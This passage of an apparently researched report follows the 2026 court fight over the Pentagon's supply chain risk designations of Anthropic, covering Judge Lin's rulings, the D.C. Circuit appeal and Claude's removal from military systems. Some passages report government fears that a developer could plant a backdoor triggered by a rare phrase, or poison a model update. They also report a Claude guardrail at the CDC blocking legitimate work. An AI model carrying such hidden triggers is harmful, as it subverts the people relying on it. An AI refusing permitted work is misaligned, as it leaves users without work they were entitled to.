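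Michael could have contradicted Ramasamy in his own second declaration but did not. Hamilton, the government's lawyer, did not dispute the point at the hearing either, S&P Global reported. He admitted that he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change Claude without the Pentagon's consent. By August, the government had retreated further from the claim that Anthropic had hidden access.

Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit in April that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models and that the Pentagon could test them before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

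Ramasamy's evidence does not rule out the government's other fear, that Anthropic might sabotage a future update. A malicious developer might hide a function that only a rare phrase activates, and testers cannot try every prompt. An air gap would keep the developer from sending that phrase directly, but it would not remove the hidden function from a model the Pentagon had already accepted.

Lin replied that this danger was not specific to Anthropic. Most technology suppliers could probably hide something in an update. The danger remains, but her answer shows how much the government's case depended on motive. If every AI company could sabotage its product in a similar way, officials need a good reason to think that Anthropic would.

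### Why open disagreement was not sabotage

Section 3252 applies when an adversary may sabotage a covered system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read these words as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt positions taken during contract negotiations." A saboteur usually needs the victim to keep trusting the system. Anthropic, by contrast, had told the Pentagon which uses it would not accept and had offered to help with a switch to another supplier.

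The Senate committee that proposed the law was worried about suppliers introducing counterfeit or malicious code, which supported Lin's reading. Lin found it hard to see how a company could sabotage or subvert a computer system by announcing restrictions on its use. The restrictions might make the system less useful to the Pentagon, but officials would know about them before deciding whether to buy it.

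This refutes the idea that the restrictions themselves were sabotage. The government also argued that Anthropic's hostility showed it might commit sabotage later. Section 3252 covers risks as well as completed acts, and someone who argues openly can still take revenge in secret. Employers often cut off a dismissed worker's computer access for this reason, even if the worker has done nothing wrong.

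Lin found that the Pentagon had not explained why it expected sabotage from Anthropic. She wrote that sabotage "would ordinarily be a surprising culmination" to months of cordial negotiations. Anthropic later told the D.C. Circuit that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and stayed in the supply chain. That argument is persuasive if the government suspected a long-running plot, but less so if officials thought the dispute itself had turned the company against them. In that case, however, they needed some evidence of the change beyond the dispute.

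At the hearing, the government seemed to argue that a supplier becomes an adversary when it "pushes back" on the Pentagon or questions it. Lin called this "deeply troubling." She objected that nearly every supplier bargains, and many ask awkward questions. If that were enough, officials could use Section 3252 to avoid the usual protections for contractors whenever a negotiation went badly.

Lin assumed, without deciding, that an American company can be an "adversary" under Section 3252, and found that Anthropic's conduct still did not fit the rest of the definition. When she criticized the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a saboteur, she was objecting to using the label because a company had expressed disagreement. An American company that planted malicious code for a foreign government would be a very different case.

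Her interpretation also was not binding in the parallel case about Section 4713, which has a broader definition. The D.C. Circuit ruled in September that Hegseth had acted reasonably in finding a supply chain risk under that law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### The missing steps

Even if Anthropic had met the definition, Hegseth could exclude it only after finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He stated this conclusion without giving reasons in his formal determination, his letter to Anthropic and six letters to congressional committees. The joint recommendation also stated it without reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the Pentagon's papers to show that anyone had considered an alternative.

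The Pentagon had several fairly obvious alternatives. If it feared a poisoned update, it could have kept the version it had already tested and refused new ones. It could also have tested replacements for longer, or stopped using Claude through ordinary contract procedures. These measures might not have been enough. The government's lawyer told Lin that the Pentagon should not have to go contract by contract to keep Claude out of its systems, which could be a legitimate reason for a broader exclusion. But courts generally judge an agency by the reasons its officials gave when they acted, and no official had given this reason at the time.

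Section 3252 requires the letters to Congress to discuss alternatives to the designation. Hegseth sent six identical letters, and the government conceded at the hearing that they contained no such discussion. Lin treated the omission as evidence that Hegseth had recited the legal test without applying it.

The third defect was that Michael wrote the risk assessment, which Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write. Michael said his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI after several reorganizations in 2025, because of its "institutional and subject matter expertise." Lin answered that Michael had not said the intelligence under secretary was unavailable or that the Pentagon had changed its regulations.

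The Pentagon had a sensible reason to want an AI specialist's opinion, and Michael's office could have advised the intelligence under secretary. But giving Michael the whole assessment removed an important check, because he was also one of the main negotiators. The intelligence under secretary oversees the agency that had vetted Anthropic for its security clearance, so an assessment from the under secretary's office might have compared Michael's suspicions with the agency's earlier findings.

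The joint recommendation added some confusion by attributing the risk analysis to the chief information officer, although the analysis attached to it was Michael's.

The Pentagon could correct all three defects by redoing the work, just as it could correct the lack of notice. They mattered less to Anthropic's future than Lin's reading of "sabotage" did, but they made it harder to believe that officials had studied a threat before deciding how to respond to it.

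### Signs that the decision came first

Hegseth ordered the designation on 27 February and called his decision final. Michael signed his memorandum on 2 March, and the other officials made their recommendation the next day. The order of events suggested to Lin that the Pentagon had written its reasons to justify a decision Hegseth had already made.

An older document, dated 26 February, was a preliminary report on Anthropic that a private company had prepared for the Pentagon. Hegseth had first threatened the designation two days earlier. The government asked to keep the report under seal and, as *Anthropic vs. DoW #5* noted, would not name the company. The public therefore cannot assess the report, but Lin wrote that it did not support the risks the Pentagon relied on.

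Lawyers call a stated reason a "pretext" if it conceals the real one. Lin relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York*, a 2019 Supreme Court case about a plan to ask people on the census whether they were citizens. The government said it wanted the information to enforce voting rights law. The Court concluded from the internal record that officials had contrived that explanation, and sent the decision back to the agency. Under the same case, judges may not reject an official reason just because officials also had other motives. So Anthropic needed evidence that the Pentagon had not really acted out of fear of sabotage.

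Its best evidence was the "very close" email that Michael sent Amodei on the morning of 4 March, two days after writing that Anthropic was an "unacceptable national security threat." Hegseth had already signed the designation, but Anthropic had not yet received it. According to the email, the Pentagon wanted only one more change, which was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a clause about the bulk collection of data.

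Lin found it "exceedingly difficult" to reconcile this message with the memorandum. The requested change makes that harder still, because it might have affected how much surveillance the contract allowed but would not have stopped Anthropic from poisoning Claude's training data. If Michael believed the company might do that, it is hard to see why he was ready to sign a contract with it if two or three words were changed.

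Michael said in his second declaration that continuing the talks did not undermine the designation, and that the Pentagon would consider any information that might justify changing it. Governments do negotiate with companies and countries they have penalized, and officials may prepare for talks to fail while trying to make them succeed. That would explain why Michael kept talking, but not why agreement on a surveillance clause would have made a potential saboteur safe. The email fits better with officials seeing the designation as leverage, a use that Section 3252 does not allow.

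Later that day, the news site The Information published an internal message in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and criticized Trump. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the leak encouraged the administration to carry out its threat. Hegseth's papers are dated the previous day, however, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that officials knew about the message when he signed them. Semafor's sources may have been wrong about the leak's effect, or officials may not have firmly decided to send the designation even though Hegseth had signed it. Lin did not rely on the leak in March.

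Amodei wrote the next day that the talks had been productive. Michael then said on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

Lin also pointed to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act and to the Pentagon's years of praise for the company. These facts are weaker evidence than the email, since officials can change their minds about a supplier. But the Pentagon had no record of concern about sabotage before Hegseth threatened the designation, and it produced a full case within four days of his public order. Lin concluded that its reasons "appear pretextual." Her record was incomplete, and the government would have another chance to explain itself before her final ruling.

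### The order with "absolutely no legal effect"

Of the government's actions, Hegseth's post on X was the one it defended least. Hamilton conceded at the hearing that he knew of no statute authorizing the ban on doing business with Anthropic and that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all." He said the post mattered legally only because it led to the formal designation.

Michael had already contradicted the ban in public. On the early March podcast, he said Boeing could "have at it" if it wanted to use Anthropic's technology to build commercial jets, Semafor reported. Hegseth's post prohibited this, because Boeing is a major military contractor.

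To win its APA challenge to the post, Anthropic had to show that the post was unlawful and that it was a "final" agency action, the only kind courts can generally review under the APA. Hamilton's concession established the first point, because an order without any legal basis is beyond an official's authority. On the second, the government argued that the post was only a step toward the designation and that Lin should review only the designation. If she had agreed, she could have suspended the designation under the APA but not the post's much broader ban on private business with Anthropic.

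Under *Bennett v. Spear*, a 1997 Supreme Court decision, an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The ban clearly met the first requirement, because Hegseth had written that it took effect immediately and that his decision was final, and nothing in the later designation withdrew it.

The second part was harder because the government insisted that the post had no legal consequences. Lin looked at what Hegseth had claimed to do, which was to prohibit contractors from dealing with Anthropic. Major law firms had promptly warned their clients. Contractors had good reason to treat a command from the defense secretary as binding, and his instruction to designate Anthropic led to a legal exclusion within days, though the government could reply that a law firm's warning is a practical consequence rather than a legal one.

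The government's position would also have allowed an official to announce an unlawful ban, let businesses obey it, and then avoid review by admitting that it was unlawful. The ban was still a threat because Hamilton had refused to accept an order against enforcing it while the Pentagon was "continuing to assess the situation."

Lin found that the post probably violated the APA for another reason. Hegseth had ordered the designation before completing any of the steps that Section 3252 requires, so the later paperwork could not justify the order.

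Lin did not decide whether Trump had exceeded his powers by banning Anthropic across the government. Anthropic had raised that claim separately, and she had already found that the president's order probably violated the First and Fifth Amendments.

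## What changed in practice after the injunction?

Lin's order took effect on 2 April, after the seven days she had given the government to seek an emergency stay. Civilian agencies could use Claude again almost immediately. Much less changed at the Pentagon, because the Section 4713 designation still shut Anthropic out of the department's work. Only the D.C. Circuit could review that designation, and on 8 April the court refused to suspend it.

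### The D.C. Circuit's refusal

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March for a stay, which would have suspended the designation while the judges considered whether it was lawful. It sent them Lin's ruling on the night she issued it, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao denied the stay on 8 April in an order with a four-page unsigned statement attached.

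The D.C. Circuit judges applied the test from *Nken v. Holder*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. It closely resembles the test Lin used, although a company asking for a stay must make a "strong showing" that it is likely to win. Unlike Lin, the judges did not assess Anthropic's chances of winning and ruled only on the balance of harms. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult", found little precedent on them, and were not sure that they could review the designation at this stage. They also did not decide whether the law gave them no power to grant a stay, as the government had suggested.

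The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it had no way to recover lost revenue from the government. But they thought its constitutional claims were mostly about money. They reasoned that a hearing before the designation would have helped Anthropic only by preserving its contracts, and that the company had not shown that the measures were keeping it from speaking while the case went on.

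They were also unsure how large the losses were. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. Refusing the Pentagon may even have helped the business. Amodei had told employees that "we're #2 in the App store now", and Digiday, a marketing trade site, had suggested that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might prove to be Silicon Valley's best marketing spend in years.

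The judges thought a stay would harm the government by forcing the military to go on dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during the war with Iran, which had begun in late February. Anthropic had ruled out uses that the Pentagon considered essential, and the Pentagon depended on the company for updates to a model with built-in safeguards. They had recently disagreed about whether the existing policy allowed certain military uses, and Amodei had publicly accused the department of "straight up lies." The judges concluded that the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI in wartime outweighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

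How serious that danger was depends on what a stay would have required. If it had worked like Lin's order, the Pentagon could still have canceled its own contracts and removed Claude from its systems. The Pentagon was also still using Claude by choice. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, had said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to other models. The judges' concern applied more strongly to contractors, because without the designation the Pentagon might have had to keep Claude out of their products one contract at a time.

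Lin weighed the harms differently from the D.C. Circuit largely because she had already found that the government had probably violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She also counted discouraging open debate about AI safety as a harm to the public (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a harm the D.C. Circuit did not mention. And much of what she suspended concerned civilian agencies and private business, where the military's needs mattered little.

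*Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, described the decision as differing from another judge's conclusions on the same issues. The results differed, but the D.C. Circuit had not yet ruled on whether the designation was legal.

The judges thought Anthropic's challenge was substantial enough to expedite the case. They gave the company until 22 April to file its brief and the Pentagon until 6 May, and scheduled oral argument for 19 May. They also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, and whether the Pentagon had taken any specific purchasing action against the company.

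The case still lasted until 25 September, when the court upheld the designation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Part of the delay came from Anthropic's decision to also ask the Pentagon to rescind the designation, which it did on 17 April, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. The Pentagon refused in early June, MLex reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. Later that month the court combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first and asked for another round of briefs.

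### What the government did to comply

On 6 April, the government told Lin that it had sent the injunction to all agencies, ordered staff to stop carrying out the bans and withdrawn its earlier guidance against Anthropic. It also said it had restored access to the company's products and directed contractors to reinstate them. Mayrell's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (2026) summarizes the filing for clients of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Pentagon had sent its own memorandum to senior leaders on 2 April, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026).

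The GSA publicly reversed itself. On 27 February it had removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, its AI platform for federal agencies, and from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of ready-made contracts for agencies. Its head, Edward Forst, said the agency "stands with the President." On 3 April the GSA withdrew its announcement of the removal in a short notice that cited the injunction, and promised to put Claude back in the catalog, in its services for outside users and in GSA Chat. The catalog mattered most, because agencies across the government buy from it, including some that Anthropic had not sued.

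Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that by 6 April, federal workers who had lost access to Claude for Government were receiving notices that they could log back in. The Energy Department posted Lin's order on its website.

Mayrell noted that the GSA was moving toward standard contract language requiring AI companies to permit "all lawful uses" of their products. If Anthropic refused that term, civilian agencies might lose their restored access to Claude under a general purchasing rule, and Lin's order did not forbid such rules.

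### An appeal on hold

The Justice Department filed notice on 2 April that it would challenge the injunction in the Ninth Circuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). Its opening brief was due on 30 April, the law firm Wiley wrote in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). On 22 April, the government instead asked the Ninth Circuit to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

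It argued that the ruling in Washington might narrow the issues, "if not obviate the need for this Court's review altogether," according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). On 27 April, the Ninth Circuit agreed to stay the appeal and ordered the government to file a motion about the next step within 21 days after the Washington case ended, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

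The government's argument applies to only part of the appeal. The D.C. Circuit could decide whether the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights in designating it under Section 4713, but Trump's ban on civilian agencies' use of Anthropic's technology was not part of that case. Waiting helped the government tactically because it had just won the first ruling in Washington, but it also left Lin's injunction in force through the spring and summer.

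In August, Lin's final judgment for Anthropic replaced the preliminary injunction. A final judgment normally leaves nothing to decide in an appeal against a preliminary injunction, but this appeal was still open in October.

### Who could use Claude after 8 April?

Suppose that a company makes navigation software for airliners and radar for fighter jets, and that its programmers use Claude for both.

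A civilian agency such as the Social Security Administration, which Lin's order covered, could go back to using Claude. It could also choose a competitor for ordinary reasons such as price.

The company's airliner business could use Claude too. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the Pentagon had not prohibited contractors from using Claude in work for anyone else, which would include civilian agencies such as NASA. Only Hegseth's post had forbidden that use, and Lin had suspended the post.

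The radar business, by contrast, could not hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on the Pentagon's contract. Its programmers also had good reason to stop using Claude to write the radar's software. The Pentagon interpreted the Section 4713 designation as forbidding that use, even though the government had told Lin that the Section 3252 designation allowed it.

The Pentagon had the most freedom because neither court had ordered it to keep using Claude or to stop. It could use Claude in operations against Iran while forbidding a contractor to use the same model in its work on a radar. Anthropic had pointed out this contradiction when it asked for the stay.

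Contractors soon found these boundaries hard to follow. By mid-July they were receiving demands from Pentagon offices and larger contractors to find Claude, remove it and certify that they had done so. *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), advice to contractors from the law firm Mayer Brown, called the result a "confusing patchwork." Offices within the same agency set different deadlines and used different wording. Some sent a form with two boxes, and at least one form was so badly drafted that a company could arguably have ticked either.

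Some main contractors wrote their own questionnaires for their suppliers. They could ask whether a supplier planned to use Anthropic's products in future, or let it choose between certifying that a comprehensive audit had found none and promising to remove them by a fixed date. Many of the questionnaires cited the federal law against false statements, so a careless answer could have serious legal consequences.

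Mayer Brown thought some of the demands went further than the contracts required, especially where a contract did not contain the relevant supply chain clause. It described the legal basis for many of the demands as unsettled. It advised checking each contract, answering narrowly and documenting the cost of replacing Claude, which the government might have to reimburse.

A large defense company has the resources to do that. A small supplier facing three different forms in a week might well drop Claude altogether, even from its civilian work. Nobody seems to have counted how many did, but each one would have given Hegseth part of what he had demanded in his suspended post.

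### The removal of Claude from the Pentagon

In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's technology within 180 days. Some accounts date her memorandum to 5 March, but the copy described in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* is dated 6 March, which would have made the deadline 2 September.

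Colonel Arlon Smith said on 20 March that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for sorting and analyzing military data, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

The injunction did little to change the Pentagon's plan to stop using Anthropic. The government told Lin that the Pentagon would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers," in the same report that described withdrawing its guidance against Anthropic, MLex reported. Lin's order expressly allowed this. By 8 April the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude from its systems, according to the D.C. Circuit. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

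Lin's final ruling in August did not stop the removal either. On 3 September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and for the defense industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was correct, because the Section 4713 designation was still in force. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) contrasted his statement with remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and reported that the administration was not entirely united on Anthropic.

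By then the 180 days had run out, and the Pentagon had not finished removing Anthropic's products. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and the company's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a summary of the BBC story for a South Korean news site, said that the work had overrun because Claude was built into several systems, and that the military had recently been using OpenAI's tools more. It put the delay at about two months, although the BBC's report came only five weeks after the original target of the end of August.

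The removal therefore took about seven months from Davies's memorandum, which shows how heavily the military had come to depend on Claude.

### The effect on Anthropic's business

In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, forecast that the measures could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars. No measurement of their actual cost appears to have been published.

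Any such measurement would be a poor test of Rao's forecast, because Lin suspended the broadest actions, Trump's ban and Hegseth's post, less than five weeks after they appeared. Even if Anthropic's losses turned out to be small, Rao might still have been right about what would have happened without the injunction.

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, including the agreement worth up to $200 million, and the chance to work for the Pentagon as a subcontractor. It may also have lost some civilian customers because of the questionnaires that contractors received in July.

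The evidence that Anthropic gained from the dispute is weak. Claude's high app store ranking shows consumer interest but doesn't measure sales to businesses. The Digiday article that the D.C. Circuit cited appeared on 9 March, the day Anthropic sued, which was too early to measure any lasting effect. Anthropic's number of large customers had doubled by early April, which is better evidence that the business was healthy but doesn't show how much faster it might have grown without the designation.

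Lin had written that the measures "would cripple Anthropic", but the D.C. Circuit considered the financial risk "relatively contained." Both could be right, because Lin was considering a government-wide ban and a threat to every military contractor's private business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit was considering only the loss of Pentagon work.

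## How did the San Francisco judge finally rule?

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and made most of her March order permanent. Her 59-page opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California follows much of the March reasoning, but the government had since changed its case. It had produced its full file on the decision, stopped arguing that Anthropic could secretly reach Claude on military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its case now rested on the claim that the Pentagon could not trust the company.

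### From a likely win to a final judgment

In March Lin had 17 days and a partial record, and she only had to predict who would win. In April she declined to halt the case while the two appeals courts considered their own cases, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). Anthropic asked for summary judgment on 10 June, and the government did the same two weeks later.

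Summary judgment is a final ruling without a trial. A judge can grant it only if the two sides have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. She must interpret the evidence in the way most favorable to the side opposing the request, then ask whether a reasonable jury could find for that side. In principle, this test was harder for Anthropic to meet than the one in March. But the government could benefit from this rule only if it had evidence, and it left most of Anthropic's sworn statements unanswered.

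Disputes about motive often need a trial because they depend on what people were thinking. Here, both sides agreed that Lin could decide from the documents, so Hegseth and Michael did not have to testify in court.

Judges review claims under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) differently, mainly asking whether the agency's own file supports its decision. The challenger has to show that it does not. The government therefore had to compile and certify an "administrative record" of the information officials had when they made the decision.

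### The government's file

The record ran to more than 1,500 pages, but the government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memorandum. The rest included his emails with Amodei, press reports, Amodei's January essay and messages from inside the agencies. Apart from a contractor's preliminary report, every document the government offered in support of the designation dated from 2 or 3 March or came from the lawsuit. To show that its doubts were older, the government pointed to an earlier email in which Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for "trust." Lin found that in the email Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

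It also argued that an official may favor a result before writing down the reasons. The Supreme Court had accepted this in *Biden v. Texas*, a 2022 case about ending an immigration program. But Lin noted that officials in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's post.

The agencies' messages also weakened the government lawyers' claim that the decisions to drop Claude were "internal IT housekeeping." State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP," and the reason given was "per POTUS," meaning the president. Homeland Security officials ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent the company stop-work orders.

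### From hidden access to trust

On 17 March Michael had sworn it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic then explained that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the danger of future updates. By the summer, the government was writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern." It now feared "model poisoning," in which Anthropic would hide something harmful in a new version. It did not claim that its audit of the existing software had found anything wrong.

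Lin treated the changing explanation as a sign of pretext. A more innocent explanation is that Michael, in a hurry, misunderstood the technology and the government later corrected him. That would still be damaging, because Hegseth had signed the designation based on a memorandum, and the main danger it described did not exist.

James Harlow, the Justice Department lawyer, defended the remaining fear at a hearing on 30 July. Parloff (2026) followed the hearing live and paraphrased the arguments in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Harlow said the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check how it was built, but cannot do that with a leading AI model, which is enormous and opaque. He added that the developer knows the model better than any customer, and that Anthropic could adopt a new moral position, train it into the next version and not tell the Pentagon. Lin asked whether a drone maker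 could also slip a self-destruct component into its next shipment. Harlow replied that AI was different even from ordinary software.

But his argument applied equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Harlow accepted that the Pentagon needed specific facts to justify losing trust in one supplier, and he offered several:

- Anthropic had refused to permit all lawful uses.
- One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation.
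- Michael worried about how the company would safeguard classified details.
- Anthropic had made the negotiations public.
- Amodei had sent staff an internal message hostile to the Pentagon's leaders.

The press published that message only after Hegseth had signed the designation. Publicizing the negotiations was speech. Harlow said the executive's question was about whether the use was right, rather than whether Claude was good enough for the task, and that the main contractor had also found the question worrying. He said the details were unsuitable for the public record, but the government could have tried to give them to Lin under seal. Lin wrote that the file did not show what the executive had meant.

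Harlow also cited the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a guardrail had blocked legitimate work. He said the Pentagon feared the same thing could happen when lives were at stake. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that all AI models have guardrails and that the company had built Claude Gov to avoid this problem.

Lin did not think these facts came close to suggesting sabotage. She wrote that the limits in Section 3252 would mean nothing if officials could designate any supplier they found too arrogant or hard to trust.

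The focus on trust also weakened the government's explanation of why it had designated Anthropic. In March it had said that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms. In the summer it said it feared tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the designation. That goes a little too far, because Hegseth had offered to drop his threat if Anthropic signed, and officials might have trusted a company that gave in. But if a contract protected the Pentagon so little, Anthropic's refusal to sign one was poor evidence that the company was dangerous.

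Lin also addressed Hegseth's private threat of 24 February, which she had left out of her March analysis of cause. She noted that he made it only after the dispute had reached the press. The government replied that officials would hardly have kept negotiating if they had been angry about publicity. Lin saw two efforts, one to close a deal in private and another to punish the company in public. The events are consistent with her account, but also with the theory that the designation was leverage.

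The Pentagon argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin responded by citing an existing rule that bars contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has suspended or debarred. The rule has an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude. To use the rule, the Pentagon would also have had to start suspension or debarment proceedings against Anthropic.

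### The *Pickering* test

This time Lin fully considered the *Pickering* test, which the government had raised too late in March. The test comes from a 1968 Supreme Court case about a teacher fired for criticizing the school board's finances in a letter to a newspaper. The teacher won, but the Court recognized that a government employer has to keep its services running, so judges weigh that interest against the employee's interest in speaking about public matters. In 1996 the Court extended the test to independent contractors, in a case about a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized county officials.

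Under the test, the government can win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway or by showing that its legitimate interests outweigh the speech.

Lin held that the test did not apply. Earlier cases had used it when an agency ended a contract, declined to award one or stopped buying from a business. Trump and Hegseth had gone much further, permanently banning Anthropic from all federal work and telling private companies to stop dealing with it. Lin also thought they had meant to warn other AI companies and contractors. She considered these actions uses of governmental power, which a customer does not have.

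Harlow conceded at the hearing that a ban on unrelated private business would look more like regulation. He said the ban was no longer part of the case because Hegseth had no authority to impose it. Mongan pointed out that the post was still online.

Lin's distinction fits the two posts well. The formal designation, taken alone, looks more like a customer's decision, because it kept Anthropic out of certain military purchases. Lin avoided this difficulty by judging the three measures together, and wrote that the government had conceded she should. According to Parloff's notes, Harlow seemed less accommodating, saying that each official had separate powers and that the defendants were "not a monolith."

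Lin then applied the *Pickering* test anyway and reached the same result. The government argued that airing objections to contract terms did not make them a matter of public concern. Lin answered that Anthropic was discussing how far the government should go in using the most advanced AI. Weighing the government's interests, she found that the measures went well beyond any reasonable response to a hypothetical risk of poisoning, and that the Pentagon had been wrong about the technology. An appeals court that thought *Pickering* applied could therefore still agree with the outcome.

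Lin also tested the limits of the trust argument. She asked Harlow whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. He would not answer yes or no, but acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never recognized that as a legitimate interest. She then asked him to suppose that officials canceled the contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that they might be anti-American. Harlow said *Pickering* would apply and the result would depend on the facts. He did not offer a clear limit on when criticism could justify distrust, and Lin cited his answer in her opinion as a warning, though a lawyer's caution about hypothetical cases is weak evidence of what officials were thinking in February.

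### The talks about Mythos

On 7 April, five weeks after Hegseth signed the designation, Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive." According to press reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

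Before the July hearing, Lin asked the government whether any agency had expanded its use of Anthropic's models. Harlow objected that the answer could reveal confidential information about national security tools and that later events were outside the administrative record. Lin suggested that people's later actions can show what they intended. Harlow said he was not authorized to answer that day and asked for a week if she wanted a written response. Mongan agreed that the question was relevant, but said Anthropic cared most about getting a final judgment quickly.

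In her ruling, Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. She concluded that the Mythos talks, like Michael's "very close" email of 4 March, were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

The talks are weaker evidence than the email. The White House and NASA did not write the risk assessment, and they might have disagreed with the Pentagon. Officials could also accept a supplier's help in finding software flaws while refusing to rely on it in combat. The National Security Agency's reported involvement is harder to explain, because the agency belongs to the Pentagon and handles some of the country's most sensitive systems. If the reports were accurate, part of Hegseth's department was adopting a new model from the company he had accused of being a potential saboteur.

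Lin did not need either piece of evidence for her APA ruling. Judges normally consider only the agency's file in such cases, but they can look beyond it when there are signs of bad faith. She admitted the email on that basis and said it only reinforced what the file already showed.

### What Anthropic won and lost

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The government punished Anthropic for its speech | Won against 14 of the 18 federal bodies |
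| The government gave it no notice or chance to respond | Won against the same 14 |
| Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation violated the APA | Won against Hegseth and the Pentagon |
| Agencies cut ties with Anthropic without legal authority | Won against nine agencies and lost against nine bodies |
| Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers | Lost |

Anthropic lost every claim against the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the Executive Office of the President and the National Endowment for the Arts because it conceded that it had no evidence they had carried out the measures. In March, Lin had used the arts agency as an example of how absurdly far Trump's ban reached. The ban did cover the agency, but Anthropic could not show that the agency had acted on it.

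The fourth claim relied on a part of the APA that forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders without legal authority. Lin ruled against the Pentagon, the Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, the GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. She found that their decisions to stop using Claude were final, and that they were unlawful because they carried out unconstitutional orders.

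Five other agencies had taken steps against Anthropic that did not clearly amount to a final decision. They were Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended access "until further guidance." The five agencies won on this claim but lost on the speech and due process claims.

The only claim Anthropic lost entirely was on the separation of powers. It argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Trump the power to order every agency to stop using its products. The best-known precedent for such a claim is the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. But under a 1994 decision, an argument that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Lin held that it was not enough for Anthropic to mention four contracting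 statutes "in passing" without suing under any of them.

The judge therefore left open whether a president may ban a supplier across the government. She decided only that Anthropic had failed to prove he may not. A future president could attempt another such ban with a better reason and a fairer procedure.

### The final orders

Lin set out the remedies in a separate order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes. It contained three kinds of relief:

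1. A declaration that the government's actions had violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the APA.
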